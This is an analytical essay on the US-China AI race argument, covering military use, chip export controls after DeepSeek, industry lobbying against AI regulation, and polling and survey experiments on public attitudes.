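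His evidence on military use is more concrete. Before the American attack on Iran in February 2026, the Pentagon's Maven system, which uses Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose over 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In a test, 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting unit of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Generals who hear this will want the same capability and will worry about opponents who have it.

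But this advantage did not come from having the newest model. Graylin cites reports that planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude, partly because certifying a model for secret work can take over a year. An army whose country's newest models were eight months behind, but which needed only three months to certify them, could have had the better system in the field. These examples show that military AI is valuable, but not how well China's armed forces are using theirs.

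The rivalry between the two countries could also become a race for AGI later. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, predicts that the AGI race will intensify as part of their wider competition. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, wrote in October 2026 only that China does "not yet" appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. The two sides disagree about what America should do, but they disagree less than one might expect about the current facts.

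### Which kinds of race does the evidence support?

Graylin separates four kinds of competition. In a simple race, the first to reach a goal wins. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and on denying things to the other. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. In a platform race, success depends on how many people build on a country's technology. He thinks the United States has put most of its effort into the first two kinds and China into the last two. This division is too neat, because the Trump administration also wants the world to use American technology, and some Chinese companies want AGI. But it helps explain how officials in both capitals can believe their side is doing well.

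The evidence for a race among companies is very strong. They have similar products, say openly that they want to be first, and overtake each other within months. The evidence for a long rivalry between the two states over economic and military strength is also strong, and China is a serious competitor. "Race" is a loose word for this rivalry because no one can say where it ends, but a government would be careless to ignore the rivalry. It includes military AI, which is already used in war enough to make competition likely, though there is too little public information about Chinese forces to say who is ahead.

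Of the proposed races, one between the two governments to reach AGI has the least evidence behind it, although American politicians have often argued as if it had the most. American companies are trying to build AGI, and some officials have wanted to help them. China has ambitious companies with much less money, a five-year plan with a cautious line on AGI, and a government that has restricted purchases of the chips it would need. This judgement could become outdated quickly. If Beijing began to gather the country's computing power under one programme, or told its companies to buy every advanced chip they could get, there would be much stronger reason to think it had joined the race.

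## Who uses the race argument, and for which policies?

People who agree that Chinese developers are only months behind can still want opposite policies, as they did when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tasks, and DeepSeek ran it for about 4 percent of o1's cost.

### One model, three conclusions

DeepSeek reported in December that it had trained V3, the model R1 is built on, for $5.6 million. Investors reacted on 27 January, and American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025) describes lawmakers and technology companies asking for stronger chip controls, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal AI standards.

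Commentators drew three main conclusions about policy. A good, cheap Chinese model supports none of them without a further premise.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Deregulate American AI companies | American rules were slowing them down, and Chinese companies faced lighter rules |
| Tighten chip controls | More chips still produce better models, and controls can keep large numbers of chips out of China |
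| Give up on chip controls | The shortage of chips caused DeepSeek's advances, and those advances are worth more to China than the missing chips |

David Sacks used the race argument against President Biden's executive order on AI. Just after Trump revoked the order, Sacks said it had "hamstrung American AI companies" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). He complained that it ignored whether China would restrict its own companies, and thought it obvious that China would not. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies must register their algorithms and pass security assessments. Sacks had a better case on the direction of Chinese policy, because regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of those measures. He also needed evidence that Biden's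 order had delayed American models. The order mostly told agencies to study AI and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and OpenAI released o1 while it was in force.

The best-known argument for tighter controls came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of training a model of given quality about fourfold each year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models on the same scale, which he considered a generous judgment. On those estimates, it would have been normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) uses a slower rate, in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every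 eight months. That is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, but still 262,000-fold over 12 years.

Cheaper training does not make chips less valuable if developers spend the savings on better models. Suppose a new method halves the cost of training. A company with $100 million can then train a model that used to cost $200 million, while a company with $10 million can train one that used to cost $20 million. The richer company gains more, even if the poorer one discovered the method.

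The case for tighter controls also depends on enforcement. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide purchases of that size but not of $10 billion or $100 billion. If controls held, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader objected that China could steal the first such models, and another answered that it would probably lack the chips to run them at scale. By that reasoning, chips for running models matter as much as chips for training them, which is why both Amodei and RAND wanted to ban sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still legally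 sell to China.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, by contrast argued against export controls in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), on the grounds that "scarcity fosters innovation". In its view, engineers who can't get large numbers of the newest chips have to find efficient methods, and China will still have those methods once it makes its own advanced chips. Chinese companies could also buy smuggled chips or rent computers abroad. Brookings recommended domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly" regulatory climate instead, so it was also arguing for light regulation.

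RAND replied that if scarcity were an advantage, small start-ups would lead the field. It also noted that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls, issued in October 2022. RAND said the H800 matched the banned H100's performance and that the Commerce Department took a year to ban it too. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

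Bresnick's estimate weakens both claims about failure. If the shortage was that mild, R1 was a poor test of the controls, and the shortage can't explain much of DeepSeek's ingenuity. It may explain some, because the H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the controls as a hindrance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* quotes him as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2025, the evidence showed that the controls had gaps, but it was too early to say whether better controls would work.

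### Privacy, weapons and a California bill

Companies were using the race argument long before R1. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million of its users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kinds of law would help. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Zuckerberg named three principles: simple explanations of what companies do with data, complete control for users, and room for innovation. On face recognition, he said companies should obtain special consent, but Americans had to be able to innovate "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

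Transformer fairly presents this answer as an early attempt to fend off regulation, but leaves out the consent rule that Zuckerberg accepted in the same sentence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that his prepared notes warned, more bluntly, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He was therefore ready to cite China as a reason to oppose both privacy rules and competition law, which have little in common except that both affect Facebook.

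Defence suppliers used the argument to ask for spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so these figures are better evidence of what the companies stood to gain than of what their speeches achieved.

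Wang continued the campaign the day after attending Trump's inauguration, with a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Google also used the race argument in early 2025, when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons and its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in AI development.

OpenAI used the race argument to seek public money as early as 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

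In 2024 opponents of regulation used the race argument against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have had that effect only if the tests delayed American models long enough to matter in a contest measured in months, or drove developers away.

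Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked, because Newsom mainly objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and ignored how people would use them. Responsible Statecraft notes that the bill's opponents widely used ordinary economic arguments, and suggests that national security arguments are more powerful in Washington than in California.

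Meta supported a national campaign through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. Responsible Statecraft, a critic of the group, puts Meta's funding at more than $85 million and says the group's advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In 2025 the group ran further advertisements on Facebook and television about an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. By 2026 he was also applying the argument to data centres, claiming that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building them.

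### OpenAI's list of requests

In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting proposals for what became its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page submission signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and connected each group of requests to China.

| Request | Connection to China |
|---|---|
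| Free companies that join a voluntary federal scheme from state laws on frontier model security, such as SB 1047 | States can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones |
| Protect the right to train AI on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same work without permission |
| Keep advanced chips from China, but remove limits on the amount friendly countries can buy | Countries that don't build on American AI may build on Chinese AI |
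| Offer tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investors will otherwise put their money into projects that China backs |
| Approve AI tools for federal agencies faster | China has ambitious targets for AI in its government and armed forces |

Some of these requests are more closely tied to China than others. The request on chip exports is about China, since its purpose is to keep chips from China while selling them to other countries. The case for faster permits would be almost the same without China, because OpenAI needs electricity and power lines in the United States can take ten years or more to complete. Mentioning China makes the request more urgent without changing what it would do. OpenAI (2025) made the same link in a letter that October, which presented energy as a resource that America's AI lead depends on.

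On copyright, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones lost fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". Chinese developers may well ignore foreign copyright, which would be a real advantage. But American companies could buy licences for much of the material. Losing fair use would handicap them rather than defeat them, because they would face higher costs and some refusals while still having far more money and chips than their Chinese competitors.

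Other organisations made many of the same requests. Just Security, a law and policy site, compared the submissions and found that energy and infrastructure, pre-emption of state laws and export controls were common themes. Google also asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic cited rivalry with China to argue for fewer obstacles to deploying AI, but also for more government oversight, through teams able to test any powerful model quickly for dangers to national security.

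### Nvidia against Anthropic

Export controls divide the industry more sharply than any other policy to which the race argument is applied. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Transformer reports that a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted stronger controls. Anthropic, by contrast, wants strict controls.

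Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but they make different assumptions about the Chinese chip market. Nvidia's position assumes that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them, and that those who can't will fund a Chinese chip industry that later competes everywhere. Anthropic's position assumes that Chinese manufacturers can't replace the missing American chips in time. RAND supported that view in early 2025 with figures on Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while the leading chipmakers were tripling performance with each generation.

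Neither company has won the policy dispute. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and later permitted the more powerful H200. Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy the H200 counts against Nvidia's theory, because a government that restricts available American chips is likely to build its own industry whether or not the United States sells them.

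Events have also fit poorly with Anthropic's theory. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that several companies could make good reasoning models, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as training became more expensive. By autumn 2026, several Chinese companies were making very good ones, two to eight months behind the Americans. He can reply that the rules still had gaps, that some Chinese companies trained on answers from American models, and that the millions of chips he had in mind matter for systems nobody has built yet. Those replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test.

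Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions on export controls fit their businesses. Nvidia wants more customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys large amounts of the computing power that the controls deny them. These interests give officials reason to check both companies' arguments, but they don't show which argument is right.

### The proposed bar on state AI laws

Many people in Washington think that mentioning China helps win support for a policy. Responsible Statecraft quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that policymakers who favour regulation change their tone once he brings up China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" that officials can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

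On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race to China. They reasoned that complying with different rules in many states would take companies time and money, which would slow American AI and benefit Chinese developers. OpenAI had counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures by March.

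The number of state AI bills overstates the burden on developers, since most bills never become law and many deal with subjects such as faked images or hiring software. A law against AI imitations of a singer's voice, for example, does little to delay a frontier model. The race argument is stronger against state laws on frontier models themselves. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if one large state requires a safety test, the requirement in effect applies everywhere. A ban on only those laws would have fitted the race argument much better than a ban on nearly all state regulation of AI.

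The breadth of the ban helped unite its opponents. Forty state and territorial attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and so did 17 Republican governors. Some opponents wanted to protect children online, and others wanted to defend states' right to govern themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to save her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Many also objected that the proposal would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

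Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding. Blackburn briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the measure. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

The Senate margin exaggerates the defeat. Cruz voted for deletion because he had already lost, and some senators might have accepted a shorter or narrower ban. The earlier success in the House is also weak evidence of the argument's strength, since members were voting on taxes and spending in the same bill. The opponents' reasons are more revealing. Most did not dispute the race with China, but they wanted to protect children, musicians or state powers and did not accept that the race outweighed these aims.

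Supporters of pre-emption tried again in December 2025, but Republican leaders failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. The order could put pressure on states but could not by itself cancel their laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress". The White House published an outline for such an act in March 2026, and Leading the Future campaigned for one in that year's elections, but Congress had not passed one by election day. By then, California and New York had enacted safety laws for frontier models.

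The race argument has been more useful for stopping federal laws than for removing state ones. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said before Trump returned to office that his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American dominance. Opponents of a federal law get what they want if Congress does nothing. Overriding state laws requires majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters have to persuade members who have other priorities.

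### "Others will build it anyway"

People who worry about the dangers of AI use the race argument too. Some want chip controls to give careful developers time to make powerful systems safe. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition, build AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to do the same. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND, whose researchers supported controls. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

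Amodei used a more general form of the argument before the Senate in July 2023 to defend building frontier AI at all. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, but said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats this as an argument for acceleration presented in the language of safety.

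Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Some developers would be more careful with it than others.
3. A developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, influence standards and perhaps arrive first.
4. Careful developers should therefore stay at the frontier.

China is only one of the possible "others". Researchers who thought OpenAI was moving too fast left to found Anthropic, and the same four steps would justify their decision even if no Chinese company existed.

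The first step, that others will build AI anyway, is plausible for any one company, since the rest would carry on if it closed, but less so for all of them together. If every company builds because it expects the others to, the prediction is true partly because they believe it. The argument also leaves out how a new competitor affects the others. It hires scarce researchers, attracts investment and shows what is possible, all of which can reduce the time companies spend on safety.

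Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends partly on how much its arrival makes other developers hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first extremely powerful system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if an ordinary developer builds it, but 10 percent if a careful company does. If the careful company joins and has a one-in-four chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 20 percent to 17.5 percent. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, adding three percentage points to every developer's risk, the total rises to 20.5 percent, which is higher than if it had stayed out. In general, joining lowers the risk only if *p* × (*r* − *c*) is greater than *h*, where *p* is the careful company's chance of being first, *r* and *c* are the risks from ordinary and careful developers, and *h* is the risk that hurrying adds.

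Nobody knows these values, and every company is likely to overrate its own care. Commercial pressure can also reduce that care later. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Supporters can reply that a company at the frontier gains influence even if it never comes first, for example by publishing safety research that others adopt. Rules that bind everyone would remove the reason for hurrying, so someone who builds only because others will should welcome them. Supporters' response to such rules is therefore the best test of their sincerity.

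### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest case against the deregulatory use of the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He doesn't ask whether the race is real. He asks whether a country that removes safety rules in order to win it would become more secure. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects:

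- *Speed produces a lasting lead.* Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- *Rules slow innovation a great deal.* He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry but helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
- *Being ahead without safeguards brings more security than it costs.* He answers that weaker rules would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation soon, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

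If several countries reason in this way, each removes its protections because the others might, and all end up less safe. Abiri finds a milder version of this reasoning in China. Xi Jinping has urged officials to master core AI technologies, and Chinese regulators softened their draft rules in 2023 partly to help the industry. But China kept its political censorship and security assessments, so it gave up much less regulation than the label suggests.

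His answer on lasting leads is the best supported, since measurements from 2026 also show a gap of months. His evidence on innovation is weaker. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but cars are a poor guide to AI, where a four-month delay can erase the whole American lead. Tesla and BYD also received generous government support.

The speed at which AI spreads is a problem for his third answer too. If Chinese developers release equally capable open-weight models a few months later, American rules on American models only delay a dangerous ability, because a terrorist could download the Chinese model. This objection doesn't apply to measures that work whichever country built the model. Abiri lists a good example: having companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. Rules on testing are still useful,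 because they reduce accidents at American laboratories and can catch a danger before anyone else reproduces it, but they aren't enough on their own.

Abiri defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the view that an extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Few of the people he quotes go that far. Altman told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and Anthropic asked for government testing. A moderate supporter of the race argument could accept safeguards that cause little delay and reject only those that cause a lot. The dispute would then be about whether each rule reduces risk enough to justify the delay, which Abiri's general argument does not settle.

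He also says that the policy survives because it serves powerful interests, namely companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He has good reason for suspicion, since companies have used the same rival to argue against privacy rules, competition law, copyright claims and safety tests. But people who stand to gain from an argument may still be right. Nvidia and Anthropic both profit from their positions on export controls, and at least one of them must be wrong about which policy would help the United States more. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, and says that they did not influence its findings. Those donations do not determine whether its claim that scarcity fosters innovation is true.

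A speaker's interests help readers decide how much checking a claim needs. A reader can discount a company's unsupported forecast that a law will hand victory to China, and still take seriously a delay that has been measured or a contract that the law made impossible. Liang's remark about chip bans needs the same scrutiny, because he would have liked the United States to lift them and so had a reason to exaggerate the harm they did to DeepSeek. Yet his complaint helped Americans who wanted to keep the bans, because it suggested the bans were working.

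## Does the race argument change what the public wants?

Companies and politicians have mostly made the race argument to Congress, federal agencies and presidents, but they often add that the public is on their side. Their opponents also claim public support, and both sides can cite polls. Many Americans think their country should lead the world in AI, but in other polls most want strict rules even if China takes the lead as a result.

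Polls like these record what people think, so they can't show whether the race argument changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to present the argument to some people but not others and compare their answers. The closest known attempt for AI dates from 2018.

### How the question shapes the answer

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey from that spring in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two percent chose 6 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) seems to show that fewer people consider American leadership important. Of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed that June, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

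RAND's 72 percent includes people just above the middle of the scale, while Pew's 43 percent includes only those who feel strongly, so the difference is not evidence that enthusiasm collapsed in a year. In RAND's full results, about 44 percent chose 9 or 10, almost the same as Pew's figure. Another 34 percent of Pew's respondents said American leadership was "somewhat" important, which brings Pew's total to 77 percent, slightly above RAND's 72. Both surveys show that most Americans would like their country to lead and that a little under half care a lot about it.

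Unlike those two surveys, the polling firm Change Research's surveys asked people to give something up for that lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters chose stricter rules even when they were told that China might take the lead. The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that advocates slower AI development, had offered people a similar choice in a 2024 poll that it shared with TIME.

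| Poll | Sample | Question | Result | Who paid for or published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Choose between a "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and going as fast as possible to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach | AI Policy Institute |
| Swartz, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Choose whether to have stricter rules at home even if they make American companies less competitive | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research |
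| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 | RAND, from its own income and philanthropic gifts |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Choose whether to have stricter rules even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Say how important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all | Pew, whose main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts |

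The rating questions are good evidence that Americans like the idea of leading, but they are a poor measure of what Americans would sacrifice for it, because a respondent can give a 10 to AI leadership, child safety and cheap electricity in the same survey. RAND overstated the evidence when it wrote that the public appears to think winning the race should be "a top national priority", since nobody had asked respondents to rank their priorities.

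The forced choices come closer to the race argument that a country can't have both the rules and the lead. They show that most voters don't give up the rules just because a pollster presents this trade-off. But respondents may not have believed the trade-off was real. Someone who thinks safety rules would hardly slow American companies can choose the rules without expecting to lose anything. "Stricter rules" is also vague enough for each voter to imagine a rule they favour, such as protection for children or a limit on data centres, so support for a particular testing law might be lower. Swartz also writes only of "a majority", which could be narrow or very large.

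Voters favoured rules while also caring about competition with China. In the Change Research survey of March 2025, majorities also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. In 2026, Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

### Sponsors and their questions

The AI Policy Institute's question made the careful option unusually attractive by saying it would keep dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, which gave people whose main fear was China a good reason to choose it. The alternative offered only speed and being first. The 75 percent support for the careful option therefore reflects both concern about safety and a desire for security against countries like China.

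Another question in the same poll had a similar problem. Half of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing. Only 23 percent wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Respondents who chose the more popular answer still had to accept the premise that America was ahead and would use its position to constrain others. Sixty-three percent also wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. Many people who reject racing to build superintelligence evidently still want to keep the technology from China.

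In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported for Semafor on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI safeguards and copyright protection. More respondents supported these policies than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign called the subject "a vote-moving issue", but the poll compared how popular several positions were, which doesn't show that any of them would decide a vote. The polls taken before the 2026 elections give little reason to think they would.

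A poll can be right even if its sponsor has an interest in the result, and the polling firm and the two advocacy groups reached similar conclusions with different questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds some support. On a question that appears not to have mentioned China, 41 percent of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27 percent expected it to go too far. Polls that mention China still find majority support for rules, which suggests that the word alone doesn't turn people against regulation. The comparison with the Stanford question is rough, because the surveys differ in much more than whether they mention China.

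### Who do people think is ahead?

Chinese models trail American ones by some months, but few Americans believe their country leads. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

Pew's figures complicate the Change Research question, which asked voters whether they would risk ceding America's lead, because most of them may not have thought America was ahead. Some may have chosen strict rules because they believed the race was already lost, and others because they didn't know who was winning. Officials who hear that voters would "let China win" should know that many of those voters think China is already ahead.

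The belief is older than DeepSeek's success. In June 2018, researchers at Oxford surveyed 2,000 Americans, asking about half to rate US research in AI and the rest to rate China's. Forty-six percent of the first group rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent of the second group rated Chinese research that highly. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which presents these results, suggests that press stories about China catching up could be the reason. It also warns that exaggerating China's abilities could raise tensions between the two countries.

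If fear of falling behind made people want to win, those most likely to think China was ahead should care most about American leadership. Pew's results show the reverse for both party and sex:

| Group | China is more advanced | US is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 9% | 34% |
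| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |

These are group averages, so individual Republicans who think China is ahead may still be especially eager to win. But the averages make it doubtful that telling more people about Chinese progress would by itself increase support for racing. People seem to differ more in how much they value national leadership than in how worried they are about who is ahead.

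Americans differ even more by age than by party. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those aged 18 to 29. A larger share of the younger group, 36 percent, said it was of little or no importance. RAND had also found that ratings rose with age, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one survey. Pew's single survey can't show whether today's young adults will care more about leadership as they get older.

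RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars cared more about American leadership, even after it accounted for age, sex and education. They were hardly more worried about China leading. RAND inferred that many people want America to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, and that worry about China comes from broader views of the country. This is plausible, but people who already like technology may both use it more and value American leadership more. Concern about Chinese leadership did not keep large numbers of people from trying the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, which RAND noted became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores in January 2025.

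### A poll with a different answer

Another poll from June 2026 found that far more Americans think their country is ahead. Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The firm has no connection with Public First Action, which campaigned in the American elections (GZERO Media, 2026). According to Futurism, 51 percent of the Americans surveyed said the United States was leading, 24 percent said China was, and 25 percent didn't know.

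Part of the difference from Pew probably comes from the answers people could choose. Pew let people say that the two countries were equal, and nearly a fifth did. Public First's three reported answers add up to 100 percent, so people who thought it was a tie had to pick a side or say they didn't know. But removing the option of a tie should raise the share naming China, and that share was 12 points lower than in Pew's survey. Something else must explain the drop, such as who took part or how the questions described leadership. Public First asked about "capability and innovation", while Pew asked who was more advanced in developing AI. Americans may not have firm views on which country leads, since their answers vary this much between surveys.

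In 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, more people named China than the United States as the leader. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) emphasised that the 11 included close American allies. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that at least 40 percent put China ahead in Canada, Britain and France, and that only 23 percent of Germans thought the United States was ahead. Public First did not poll anyone in China.

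The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says that "a clear majority" in all 11 countries put China first. But the figure of "at least 40 percent" suggests that in some countries China was only the most common answer, with many people undecided. The same poll found that people trusted Chinese AI less than its reputation for capability might suggest. That lack of trust may matter more than the ranking to an administration that wants the world to build on American technology, because governments need to trust a supplier as well as think it capable.

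### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment that they included in the same 2018 survey. They divided the 2,000 adults at random into four groups of about 500. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The control group read nothing else. Each of the other groups also read one message:

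- *Nationalism.* Some military and industry leaders wanted much more government spending on AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- *War risks.* Both countries might rush to deploy military systems that they didn't fully understand, with catastrophic results. Elon Musk warned that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
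- *Common humanity.* This message contained the same warning about military systems, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a disaster but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

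| Group | Agreed with investing | Disagreed with investing | Agreed with cooperating | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | −0.06 |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | −0.03 |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | −0.12 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | −0.01 |

The nationalist message, a fairly pure form of the race argument, did not increase support for military investment. Only the warning about war had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement with investing by 27 percent.

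The 27 percent figure is easy to misread because a percentage change in an average close to zero can make a small change look large. The researchers scored each answer from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, and assigned the average score to people who said they didn't know. The percentages in their appendix imply that the mean was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45, or 27 percent lower, in the group that read about war. That is a drop of about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. If the control group's average had been 0.2, the same drop would have been more than 80 percent.

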